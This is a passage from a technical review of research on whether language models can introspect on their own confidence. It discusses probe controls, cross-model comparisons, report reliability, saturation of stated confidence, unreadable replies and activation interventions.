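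Ji-An and colleagues chose some of the weights by fitting a probe to tell moral sentences from immoral ones, and used principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, for others. The model labelled new sentences more accurately as the number of examples grew. It did best with the morality probe, and did better with components that explained more of the variance. The team concluded that models can monitor some of their activations, but along far fewer dimensions than the activations contain.

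Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, replied that a model could predict the probe's labels just by reading the sentences. Anyone who sees "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" with one label, and kinder sentences with the other, can guess the rule without access to the model's activations. To break the link with meaning, they shuffled the moral labels before fitting a new probe. Its direction was arbitrary, but its labels still came from the model's activations. The model's accuracy fell to nearly what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

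Principal components have no labels to shuffle, so Singh and colleagues instead fitted a classifier to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer, as a control. With the same number of labelled sentences, the classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

The embedding result weakens the case for access more than the other result does. An arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from examples, so a model that fails to report it may still have access to it. But if the label can be predicted from the words alone, a correct label isn't evidence of access. Singh and colleagues claim only this, and not that the model lacks access.

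Singh and colleagues repeated the check on an experiment more closely related to confidence. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models text that contradicted a fact they knew, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome. They computed how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from 30 examples. For their check, Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The table shows the share of levels predicted correctly.

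| Model and answer | Model's own predictions | Classifier given two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, known fact | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-70B, contradicting claim | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, known fact | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-27B, contradicting claim | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The classifier never saw the contradicting text or any sign of a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect it picked up on how common the names are, since models hold facts about common names more firmly. The comparison may favour the classifier somewhat, because it could train on up to 450 examples.

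For confidence, the matching control is a predictor given only the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained one that mostly beat their probe on trivia, so the wording of the questions could explain why a report agreed with that probe. The probe did better on cities and simple arithmetic, which makes them more promising places to look for privileged access. A report based entirely on the question's text can still be accurate if the questions that look hard are the ones the model gets wrong.

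Showing that the text would be enough doesn't show what a model uses. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the internal quantity while keeping the text the same. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to report a single neuron's activation at a given token through an added numerical output. On new text, the reports correlated highly with the true values. The team then replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was processing the text. For neurons in late layers, at any token but the last, the correlation between the reports and the new values fell to chance. It was highest for early layers and tokens near the end of the text, where it reached 0.86 for neurons in the second layer.

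Tang and colleagues call this "causal bypass", because the model had learned to predict the neuron's value from other information that normally goes with it. They found a similar pattern when Gemma-2-2B reported in words whether an internal feature was active. The models had been trained only to give the right value, however they arrived at it. Adding examples with replaced values to the training removed most of the problem. Prompting a model for its confidence involves no such training, but a high correlation on ordinary questions still doesn't show whether the stated confidence comes from the internal state the probe measures or from other information that goes with it.

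### Decisions with difficulty controlled

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman tried to measure the apparent difficulty of questions thoroughly enough to control for it. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, with the aim of getting as many right answers as possible for the team. The prompt includes earlier questions with feedback on how the teammate did. A model that can tell which questions it will get wrong should pass those on.

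Ackerman controlled for the question's length, the share of its characters that aren't letters, and its subject. He also controlled for human difficulty ratings in one set of questions and the type of answer in the other. Where a model's token probabilities were available, he added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. This last control is clever, since a model might pass on a question because people in general would find it hard.

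With these controls, the decision to answer correlated at no more than 0.3, across 17 models and four question sets, with whether the model had earlier answered the same question correctly. It correlated more strongly with the entropy of the model's earlier probabilities over the answer options, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. Correctness is a noisy measure of how sure a model is, so the correlation with entropy is a fairer test of whether the model uses its uncertainty. Imperfect controls could account for much of a correlation of 0.3, but they would less easily explain one of nearly 0.5.

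Apparent difficulty often predicted a model's decision to pass a question on at least as well as the model's uncertainty did, but the models used it badly. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted passing a question on were associated with questions the model tended to get right. Several models, for instance, were more likely to pass a factual question on if its answer was a number, although they did better than average on these questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of the better player alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on another.

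Ackerman measured models' behavior rather than their statements about confidence, because a model may imitate how people write about being unsure. This also means that we can't draw direct conclusions about stated confidence from his correlations.

Comparing answers to the same question also controls for the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* did this for models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Across questions, adding activations from early in the reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to question difficulty barely improved predictions of correctness. But those activations could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. If stated confidence also follows the probe across answers to one question, the wording of the question can't explain the agreement, but the wording of the answers still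 could, so the experiment should also control for answer length and token probability.

### The same report and another model's state

A model's report might match its internal state only because models of that kind have similar states, in which case the match would not show that the model has special access to its own. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tests for this possibility.

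Their internal quantity was the probability a model assigns to a sentence. For a pair of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, S₁ and S₂, the model's direct preference is

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked each model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and computed a stated preference from the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They averaged this over both orders of the sentences to cancel out any habit of choosing "1". They then correlated each model's stated preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including its own, across 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

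A model's reports may correlate better with its own probabilities than with another model's simply because a model is always most similar to itself, so a higher correlation within a model is not enough to show introspection. Song and colleagues make this objection to an earlier study by Binder and colleagues, in which fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. Song and colleagues instead test whether a model's reports fit its own probabilities better than expected from the similarity between the models. The strictest comparison is with a seed variant, a copy trained in the same way from different random starting values.

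On 294 sentence pairs that divided the models, the team found that a model's stated preferences fitted its own direct preferences no better than those of a seed variant or of the base or tuned version of the same model. The fit was significantly worse only for unrelated models, and the difference was just 0.03. When the team adjusted for how similar two models' direct preferences were, the correlations within a model were slightly lower than expected. The results were the same when models chose the more likely next word, even in random strings of words, where shared knowledge of the right answer can't make models agree.

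The models answered most of the questions correctly, so confusion about the task probably doesn't explain the result. But the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a model, so any advantage would be hard to detect. Only one family, OLMo-2, had seed variants, at two sizes. The probability of a sentence also differs from the chance that an answer is right, so a model could in principle lack access to the first but have access to the second.

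Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied a cross-model control to correctness probes, without using verbal reports. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For example, they fitted one probe to Qwen's activations and another to Llama's, taken after each model had read the same question, to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly. On the full test sets, probes fitted to a model's own activations generally did little or no better than probes fitted to another model's.

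One reason a model's own activations predicted its success no better than another model's is that the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Signs that Llama knows an answer are therefore also signs that Qwen does. The team then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its success better than the other model's in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but still had no advantage on mathematics.

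The 5% advantage probably overstates how much private information there is. A probe that predicts Qwen's correctness from Llama's activations may partly rely on signs that Llama knows the answer. On the selected questions, those signs always mislead the probe, because Qwen is wrong whenever Llama is right. The probe could therefore do worse than one given only the question's wording, which would widen the gap. Still, this could happen only if the activations contain some information about what a particular model knows. The advantage grew from the early and middle layers onwards, which is consistent with it coming from the retrieval of a stored fact.

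A model's reports could match a correctness probe perfectly on mathematical questions, but the match is no evidence of privileged access if another model's activations predict the first model's success just as well. Factual questions on which similar models differ are a better test, though a hard one, because every probe in these experiments was much less accurate on them.

### Reports that follow the wrong state

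A report can depend on the model's internal state without depending specifically on the state it describes. The most detailed evidence is about affect. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, fitted probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity by contrasting responses, such as happy and sad ones. He then generated conversations between language models and a simulated user. After each turn, he asked the model to rate itself on one of the four states from 0 to 9 and compared the rating with the output of the probe for that state.

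In the first version of the paper, Martorell counted a model as introspecting if its rating rose and fell with the probe score and steering along the probe's direction moved the rating as expected. The most probable rating was nearly always the same number, so he used an average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities. In Llama-3.2-3B, this average had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 to 0.76 with the probe score from before the question, and steering had the expected effect. For some states, the link was stronger in the 8-billion-parameter model. He concluded that ratings were a workable way to track a model's internal states.

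The current version, titled *Don't Ask*, covers eight tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It compares each rating with all four probes. The rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, whereas picking a probe at random would give 8. Steering still changed the ratings, so they depend on something inside the model, but it is seldom specific to the state named in the question.

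Overlap between the probes doesn't explain much of this lack of specificity. Scores from different probes were on average nearly uncorrelated, or slightly negatively correlated, while ratings of different states had a correlation of 0.23, so a model that gave a high rating for one state tended to give high ratings for the others. The lack of specificity therefore seems to arise when the model produces the rating.

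Martorell also asked the models to rate the user and, in the third person, "the assistant." Depending on the state, the models' self-ratings had an association of 0.27 to 0.38 with their ratings of the user and 0.31 to 0.44 with their ratings of the assistant. For focus, self-ratings matched ratings of the user more closely. Much of a rating may therefore describe the mood of the conversation.

With each doubling in model size, the correlation between ratings of different states fell by 0.18 in the Llama family and 0.07 in Gemma, and ratings of the model became more distinct from ratings of the user. But size did not help the ratings follow the right probe more closely than the other probes. It made no difference in Llama and made the ratings slightly worse in Gemma. Someone who looked only at the ratings could easily have concluded that larger models were more introspective.

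A confidence report might follow a probe for how familiar the subject is, or how unusual the wording is, as closely as it follows a correctness probe. Singh and colleagues found a comparable lack of specificity when they revisited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude models sometimes correctly reported that researchers had added a concept's vector to their activations. They included trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt that described the model as obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had seemed able to detect added vectors, often reported one in these trials too. Both models also failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart when the answer options distinguished them.

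Adding a vector to a model's activations leaves the text unchanged, so a model that detects the vector must have used its internal state. The models did detect the added vectors, but they seem to have been responding to anything unusual.

### Questions that change the state

Another problem, which gives *Don't Ask* its title, is that asking for a rating shifts the probe score. Martorell read the probes on the model's previous response and again after adding the question. The ratings mostly followed the later reading, and he found no strong evidence that models used the earlier state to produce them. The shift was slightly smaller in larger models, but their ratings were not more strongly associated with the earlier reading.

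The later reading is also more likely to match the rating because both come from the same pass through the network. The probe may partly pick up the number the model is about to give, so a match could show only that the model states the number it has prepared.

The first version had already used the probe score from before the question, so timing alone can't explain why the conclusion changed. The first version's standard was also easier to meet, since a rating can track one probe while tracking three others just as well. Martorell lists limitations that affect both conclusions, including that the probes were fitted to single responses and may be less accurate in a long conversation. The ratings also concern affect, which has no answer key, so an experimenter can't check whether the probe or the report was wrong, as they could with confidence.

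Timing still matters for confidence. Kale reads his probes at the last token of a prompt that asks for confidence, where the activations may already contain the number to come. This is not a problem for predicting correctness, which was his purpose. But if someone correlated those probe scores with the reports, part of the correlation might come from the request itself. Reading the same probe at the end of the answer, before any request, would avoid this. The experimenter could also add a request of similar length on another subject to measure how much of any shift comes from asking about confidence.

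### Probes that find too much

The comparisons so far have treated the probe as a fixed standard for judging the report. Hewitt and Liang (2019) provided the classic test of whether a probe can be used this way. They gave every word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and fitted a probe to predict the labels from activations. A language model would not be expected to represent random labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised which word goes with which label. They called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task its selectivity. They found that popular probes for grammatical properties were not very selective.

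A control task for a correctness probe could assign random labels to subjects instead of words. For example, the experimenter might mark every question about rivers "right" and every question about film directors "wrong". If the probe can predict these labels on new questions about the same subjects, it could also score well on real answers by learning which subjects the model is bad at. A verbal report that agreed with the probe might then reflect only the subject of the question.

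In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show why one control isn't enough. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one sentence, and asked the model which one they had altered. They also used a linear probe to predict the altered sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

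| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained (random weights) | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe for the untrained network scored 37.2%, and this dropped to 11.3% when the team shuffled the labels, so the higher score reflects information in the activations. Even without training, the network's structure is enough to carry a trace of the added vector to later tokens, where a probe can find it. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe has found something in the activations, and probing an untrained copy of the network measures how much of it was there before any learning. A correctness probe needs both controls, since even random weights preserve a good deal of information about which words are in the question.

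The table also shows that probe and report can agree closely late in training after being unrelated earlier. Even in the released model, the agreement depends on the set-up. When Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the probe was still right 83.1% of the time, but the model was right only 37.7% of the time.

Another control is to test a probe on new kinds of text. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined probes meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true, and found that they did badly on negated statements. A probe that detected truth should have worked on those too. Rubin and colleagues found a similar weakness in probes on their untrained networks, which worked on new numbered sentences but fell to chance when the numbers were missing. The trivia probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also failed on word problems.

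If a model's reported confidence still follows a correctness probe on questions where the probe no longer predicts correctness, both probably depend on the same cue, such as familiarity.

### What a study of confidence would need

The controls can be combined in one experiment. Suppose V is model A's stated confidence, P_A is a correctness probe on A's activations, and P_B is a probe on the activations of a close relative, such as a seed variant, also fitted to predict A's answers. T is a prediction of A's correctness from the text alone. The experimenter then fits

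V = β₀ + β₁P_A + β₂P_B + β₃T + error

If A has privileged access, β₁ should be above zero, but the estimate also depends on how good the measures are. If P_B and T are poor, β₁ will include the effect of shared information they failed to capture. If P_A is poor, β₁ will be too small. The experimenter should therefore report how accurately P_A, P_B and T each predict A's answers on questions they weren't fitted to.

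| Other explanation for the match | Control | Result that would favour privileged access |
|---|---|---|
| The question looks hard | Text-only predictor; several answers to the same question | The report still follows the probe |
| Similar models have similar states | Probe on a close relative's activations | The model's own probe fits the report better |
| The report follows a broader state | Probes for familiarity and unusual wording; the model's estimate of how others would do | The correctness probe fits the report best |
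| The request changes the state | Probe read before the request | The earlier score still predicts the report |
| The probe memorises or reads trivial features | Random labels by subject; untrained network; new datasets | The probe does much better than its controls |

Passing all of these controls would make privileged access a good explanation, but the evidence would still be correlational. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires that the report be accurate, that changing the internal state change the report, and that this influence not pass through text the model has already written. Without the last condition, a model could qualify by writing a hesitant answer, reading it and lowering its stated confidence, which any reader could do.

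The same paper also requires the report to come from a representation of the internal state itself. Singh and colleagues set a similar condition for introspection in a strong sense. Their example of something that fails it is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. The rule would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but few people would call it introspection. A confidence report can be useful without meeting this condition, since translating uncertainty directly into a percentage would serve a user just as well.

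A null result is also hard to interpret. If a model reports 95% confidence for nearly every answer, its reports can't track any model's probe, including its own. These controls then can't show whether the model lacks access to its internal state or has access but doesn't express that state as a usable number.

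## Whether the model can and does report as asked

Suppose a model's internal state supports a confidence of 60% in some answer. Its report can fail to express that in at least four ways, shown here with invented replies:

| Failure | Reply | Pattern over many questions |
|---|---|---|
| No readable number | "I believe this is correct." | Many replies can't be scored |
| Saturation | "95%" | Nearly every report is close to 100% |
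| Copying | "75%", after a prompt containing "e.g. 75%" | Reports bunch at the example's number |
| Following the tone | "40%", after a warning about overconfidence | Reports rise and fall with the wording |

Unreadable replies and saturation show a lack of reporting competence, because the model doesn't turn a graded internal quantity into a usable number. Copying the prompt's example and following its tone are prompt compliance, because the number comes from the prompt. The patterns can overlap. If that example is 95%, copying looks like saturation until the experimenter changes the example.

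All four can distort comparisons between models. A small or base model may be bad at producing a number in the requested form, and a tuned model has learned to comply with requests. Either trait can change how well the reports match a probe, even if the models contain equally good information about their own answers.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Treat each score as a true part plus random error. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the true part. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true parts, they add nothing to the covariance between the probe score and the report, but they do make each score more spread out. The correlation therefore shrinks:

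observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of probe × reliability of report)

Unreliable measurements lower the observed correlation between two variables, an effect psychologists call attenuation. Suppose a small and a large model both have a true correlation of 0.7 between probe and report, and a probe reliability of 0.8. If the small model's reports have a reliability of 0.2, the observed correlation is 0.7 × √0.16 = 0.28. If the large model's reports have a reliability of 0.8, it is 0.7 × √0.64 = 0.56. An experimenter who sees the correlation double could easily conclude that self-knowledge improves with model size, when only the reliability of the reports differs. The same mistake is possible when comparing a base model with its tuned version.

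*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected answers and stated confidence from 33 frontier models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. Cacioli reran one model, GLM-5, three months later with the same prompt. On the 598 questions in both runs, its two sets of confidence reports correlated at 0.71, which is a rough estimate of their reliability.

Changing the format gives a much lower figure. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* asked its five Qwen2.5 models for confidence as a percentage and as one of five labels, and the two reports correlated at 0.126. If both formats measure the same thing equally well, that correlation is the reliability of each. In the example above, a report reliability of 0.126 would give an observed correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.53 for a reliability of 0.71.

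These estimates can't be compared directly because they come from different models and measure reliability in different ways. Habits tied to a particular prompt count as reliable when the same prompt is rerun, but as error when the format changes. A model that always picks its most likely token should normally repeat its report exactly, which would give a reliability of 1 even if the reports were meaningless. Varying the wording is therefore a better test.

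Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula undoes the attenuation, so 0.28 / 0.4 gives back 0.7. When reliability is low, a small error in estimating it can change the corrected correlation substantially. If the experimenter had estimated the small model's report reliability as 0.1 instead of 0.2, the corrected correlation would be 0.99.

The formula also assumes that errors are random, which copying can come close to. If a model reports its internal score perfectly except on a random share k of questions, where it copies an example equal to its average report, the correlation drops from 1 to √(1 − k), or 0.71 when it copies half the time. Saturation doesn't fit the assumption, because whether a report is stuck at the top of the scale depends on the internal score.

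### Reports stuck near 100%

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, also by Cacioli, gave seven tuned models 524 trivia questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the readable reports were 95 or higher. The lowest rate for any model was 72.4%.

Cacioli also applied a preregistered screen. The idea comes from personality testing, where psychologists check that someone has answered a questionnaire meaningfully before they interpret the scores. The screen splits reports at 50% and rejects a model if more than 95% fall on the same side. All seven models failed, and two never reported less than 50% in over 500 replies.

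Splitting at 50% is crude, since a model whose reports ranged evenly from 55% to 100% would also fail, although its reports could be very informative. The reports here really were bunched at the top, but the cut-off makes a difference elsewhere. When Cacioli screened the 33 frontier models on MMLU with a cut-off of 90%, 28 passed.

The screen can also pass useless reports. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) tested an earlier version on artificial response rules, including one that stood by a random 80% of answers. That rule passed, although its decisions were unrelated to whether the answers were right. Passing shows that the responses vary enough to be worth analysing, but an experimenter still has to check whether they vary with correctness.

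Saturation limits agreement even when a report never contradicts the internal score. If the internal score follows a bell curve, and the model reports 50% for the lowest 8% of scores and 100% for the rest, the correlation between report and score is just 0.55, even though the report rises only when the score does. If the model reports 100% for all but the lowest 3%, the correlation drops to 0.40.

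The seven models' reports still had AUROCs of 0.527 to 0.683. Rare low reports can still be useful, so *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* goes too far in arguing that no deployed system could act on a signal that is identical for 97% of answers. If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and its only low reports are on eight of the wrong ones, its AUROC is 0.63. A user who checked those eight answers would catch more than a quarter of the errors with no false alarms, but couldn't use the reports to rank the other 92.

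Cacioli argues that the models carry information that their reports lose. His evidence is that stated confidence, averaged over the seven models, had a rank correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty. But this average comes from the reports themselves, so it can't show that the models had information they didn't report. Internal scores are better evidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes models of this size whose entropy over possible tokens separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their saturated reports do.

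An experimenter who records only a model's yes-or-no answers can miss a signal in its stated confidence. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models on some trials, then asked each model whether anything had changed and how confident it was. Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed on all 190 readable trials, so its answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But its confidence averaged 0.62 on altered trials and 0.86 on unaltered ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.647. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the altered trials with 95.8% accuracy, so only part of the signal reached the output.

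The experiment concerns changes to activations, not confidence in answers. These changes might also lower any confidence the model states, so the difference doesn't show that the model recognised them. It does show that two parts of one reply can carry very different amounts of information.

Poor confidence reports can also score well on calibration. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, the recalibrated confidence labels had an ECE of 0.037 on the 842 questions for which all the signals were available, better than the 0.070 for agreement among sampled answers. This was largely because the labels stayed near the overall share of right answers, 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the recalibrated confidence never exceeded 0.50.

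Agreement among samples still had twice the resolution, a measure of how much the share of right answers differs between confidence levels. It also had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

### Replies without a number

Whether a model gives a readable confidence number can depend on how the question is worded, even when the wording has little to do with confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* asked the same questions in several wordings and followed each with the same request for confidence. On a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, Mistral-7B gave a readable number at least 94% of the time with three of the wordings, but only 0.2% of the time with a fourth. An average over all its results would have suggested that the model usually complies and hidden its near-total failure on that wording.

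The audit therefore calculated calibration only for combinations of model, question set and wording where at least 80% of the replies were readable. Its finding of overconfidence on MMLU-Pro is based on those combinations. The finding doesn't depend on the 80% threshold, since using 70% or 90% instead changed each model's figure by no more than two points.

The share of replies that can be scored can also differ greatly with model size. In Ferrara's experiments, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave a scorable reply on about one trial in seven, while Qwen2.5-7B nearly always did. Comparing them means comparing almost all of the 7B model's trials with a small and possibly unusual selection of the 0.5B model's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger model trained to reason at length, also often failed to give a report because it reached its word limit first.

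A badly placed request can even make a model appear unable to answer questions. In the trivia study of seven models, Cacioli also tried a ten-label confidence scale. Five of the models had answered 59% to 76% of questions correctly when asked to give their confidence as a percentage, but their accuracy fell below 5% with the labels. The label prompt asked how likely "the answer above" was to be correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* made the same request after the model had answered, but Cacioli put it in the opening instructions, before there was an answer to judge. The models may well have given a label and no answer, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether labels work better than percentages.

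Most experimenters drop unreadable replies, which is safe only if those replies are a random sample. In the trivia study, 18.8% of replies with right answers had no readable confidence, compared with 10.1% of replies with wrong ones. For a model that is right 70% of the time, dropping them would lower the measured share of right answers to 68%. If that model always reported 95% confidence, it would then seem overconfident by 27 points instead of 25.

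That bias is small, but how unreadable replies are handled can reverse a weak result. Ferrara used d′ to measure how well reports separated altered trials from unaltered ones. It is zero for guessing and positive when a model reports more changes on altered trials. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, d′ was 0.004 when he dropped the pairs with unreadable replies, and −0.122 when he kept them and scored unreadable replies as no evidence of a change. It fell because altering the activations made unreadable replies more common, so more of the altered trials were scored that way.

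For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, keeping the unreadable replies raised d′ from zero to 0.83. Almost all of that increase came from a difference in how often the replies were unreadable, rather than from a real ability to detect changes. When most replies are unreadable, neither keeping nor excluding them gives a trustworthy result.

Filling in a number for a missing report can be worse. In the first version of Cacioli's atlas, the software entered a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find one. It did this for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 replies, and the model's AUROC was 0.530, far below the 0.793 for the smaller GPT-oss-20B. Cacioli concluded that training matters more than size. On the 518 genuine reports that remain, the larger model's AUROC is 0.800, and Cacioli has withdrawn the conclusion. The new figure is still uncertain, because the share of missing reports ranged from 59%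 to 74% across subjects.

The probe gives a score for every question, including those without a readable report, so an experimenter can check whether the questions with readable reports have different scores from the rest. If they mostly have high scores, the correlation between reports and probe scores covers only part of the range. That narrower range will usually lower the correlation, even if the model reports its confidence equally well throughout.

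### Numbers and levels taken from the prompt

Prompts often include a sample number to show the required format. The two confidence requests in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* used 0.8 and 75%, but the audit didn't test whether the models copied them. Wholesale copying seems unlikely because, when the sample was 0.8, the models' average stated confidence on MMLU-Pro ranged from about 0.83 to 0.98 (calculated by adding overconfidence to accuracy), and four of the five models averaged at least 0.90.

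A proper test would vary the sample number at random and check whether the reports change with it. Zhang and colleagues experimented with different scores in the worked examples and with praise and criticism, and their results suggest that such details affect reports.

Copying a sample number and following the prompt's tone affect the measures differently. An encouraging prompt that raises every report by ten points changes calibration but not the correlation with the probe, unless some reports hit the top of the scale. Pooling several prompts adds variation unrelated to the internal score, because the prompts shift reports by different amounts. Copying one sample number for some questions usually lowers the correlation even within a single prompt.

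A model may also respond to the consequences that a prompt describes. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* included a third format, in which the model could answer or pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

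so answering pays whenever p is above two thirds. The models gave a percentage of 90 or more on 13,121 of 15,000 occasions, yet they passed on 26.8% of those same questions. A model that really had 90% confidence and acted on the scoring rule would have answered them all. The percentages may have been too high, or the mention of a penalty may have made the models pass too readily. The percentages and the decisions to answer had a correlation of −0.069, so at least one of them is a poor measure of confidence.

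A model that reports well in one format may therefore do badly in another. Cacioli compared the numerical reports of 20 frontier models with an earlier test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer. Models whose choices better separated right answers from wrong ones were no better at separating them by numerical confidence on MMLU (rank correlation 0.00). DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers and failed the earlier test's validity screen, but its numerical confidence had an AUROC of 0.769. Three Gemma 3 models passed the screen, but their numerical AUROCs were only 0.498 to 0.565.

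The two tests differed in both questions and format, so the format may not be the only cause. Even so, if a small model's percentages don't follow a probe, that result applies only to percentages on those questions. The model might do better with labels or decisions.

### Ways to separate reporting from self-knowledge

When a model nearly always prints the same number, the probabilities behind that number may still vary. The probability-weighted ratings in *Don't Ask* make use of this:

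rating = Σ d · P(d) / Σ P(d)

where P(d) is the probability of digit d as the first token of the reply. For example, a model might give 9 a probability of 0.95 and 5 a probability of 0.05 after one answer, and 0.60 and 0.40 after another. The most likely digit is 9 both times, but the averages are 8.8 and 7.4. A scale from 0 to 9 suits this method because each rating is a single token, whereas "9" and "95" can begin with the same token.

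The method has two drawbacks. First, dividing by Σ P(d) can hide an unreadable reply, because the digits may have a total probability of only 1% when the model is about to write a sentence. Experimenters should therefore report that total too. Second, the average is an internal score, like P(True). If a probe correlates with the average but not with the printed number, the information affected the output probabilities but did not show up in the answer the reader sees. Correlations can't be compared between models if one is scored by the average and the other by printed numbers.

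Asking in several wordings helps with printed numbers as well. If the errors from different wordings are independent, averaging m reports that each have reliability R gives a reliability of

mR / (1 + (m − 1)R)

With R = 0.2, averaging four wordings raises the reliability to 0.5. The small model's observed correlation in the earlier example would rise from 0.28 to 0.44, with no change in the model. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the wordings share, such as a tendency to report high confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* recommends at least two wordings that differ in scale, phrasing and output format. In its test, switching from decimals to percentages changed the overconfidence of four models by less than ten points, but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60 points to 32. The 32-point figure comes from only one wording of the questions, because the others produced too few readable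 replies.

Readers can judge a correlation between probe and report much better if they also know the share of readable replies, the number of distinct values and the share of reports near the top of the scale. Papers should give these figures separately for each model, question set and wording, because an average can hide a complete failure. A high share of readable replies is not enough. The Qwen2.5-7B base model gave readable replies at least 99% of the time, but its labels varied too little for the planned comparison with its tuned version.

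Knowing the spread also allows a fairer comparison between model sizes. If a small model reports "100" in 95% of cases and "50" in the rest, the experimenter can reduce the large model's reports to two values in the same proportions. If the large model's correlation then falls to that of the small one, its finer use of the scale is enough to explain the original difference. If the large model's correlation is still clearly higher, something else must contribute, such as better access to its internal state or fewer random errors in its reports.

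A more direct way to test reporting competence is to have a model rate something whose true value is known. *Don't Ask* also had models rate the length of their previous reply, to check whether a neutral question disturbed the probes. Because length can be counted, the same question can show how well a model puts a quantity on a scale. If a large model rates length much more accurately than a small one, its better reports of confidence may reflect the same general skill. That explanation is less plausible if both models rate length equally well.

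The control should be a quantity about as hard to report as confidence, and reply length may be too easy. An alternative is to describe a bag of red and blue balls and ask for the chance of drawing a red one, using the same scale and wording as the confidence request. If the model reports 95% for every bag, it has trouble using the scale, whatever it represents about its own answers. If it gives accurate chances for the bags but reports 95% for all its answers, it can use the scale, and its problem is specific to judging or reporting its own confidence.

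As another kind of control, Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report whether its activations had been altered, then scored it in the same way as the other models. It was right on all 100 unaltered trials and all 100 altered ones, which used alterations that weren't used in training. The scoring process can therefore detect accurate reports when a model gives them. But this doesn't show that the original model could have given such reports with a better prompt, because the fine-tuning may have created the ability.

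## Interventions that test whether an internal signal drives the report

A probe and a report can match closely even if the model never uses the probed signal to produce the report. Tang and colleagues found this with single neurons. After they replaced the neurons' values, many reports no longer matched the values. To find out what a confidence report depends on, researchers likewise have to change the activations and see whether the report changes.

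### Steering, swapping and blocking

Steering adds a vector v to the activations h at a chosen layer and token:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength and direction of the push. Swapping replaces h with the activations from another run, such as a question on which the model reported low confidence. Blocking acts on attention, the step in which each token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. The experimenter sets the attention from one token to another to zero, so that nothing can pass directly between them.

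An invented model with three activations shows how steering and swapping differ. Its report is h₁ + h₂, and later layers ignore h₃.

| Activation | Value on ordinary questions | Probe on it predicts the report | Steering it changes the report | Swapping it changes the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | varies | yes | yes | yes |
| h₂ | always 0 | no | yes | no |
| h₃ | copy of h₁ | yes | no | no |

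Steering h₂ changes the report, although h₂ plays no part in why the model's reports ordinarily differ between questions. So a direction that changes the report when steered is not necessarily the one the model normally uses. The same limit applies to Miao and Ungar's steering, which could make reports match a good accuracy probe without showing that reports normally follow the signal it reads.

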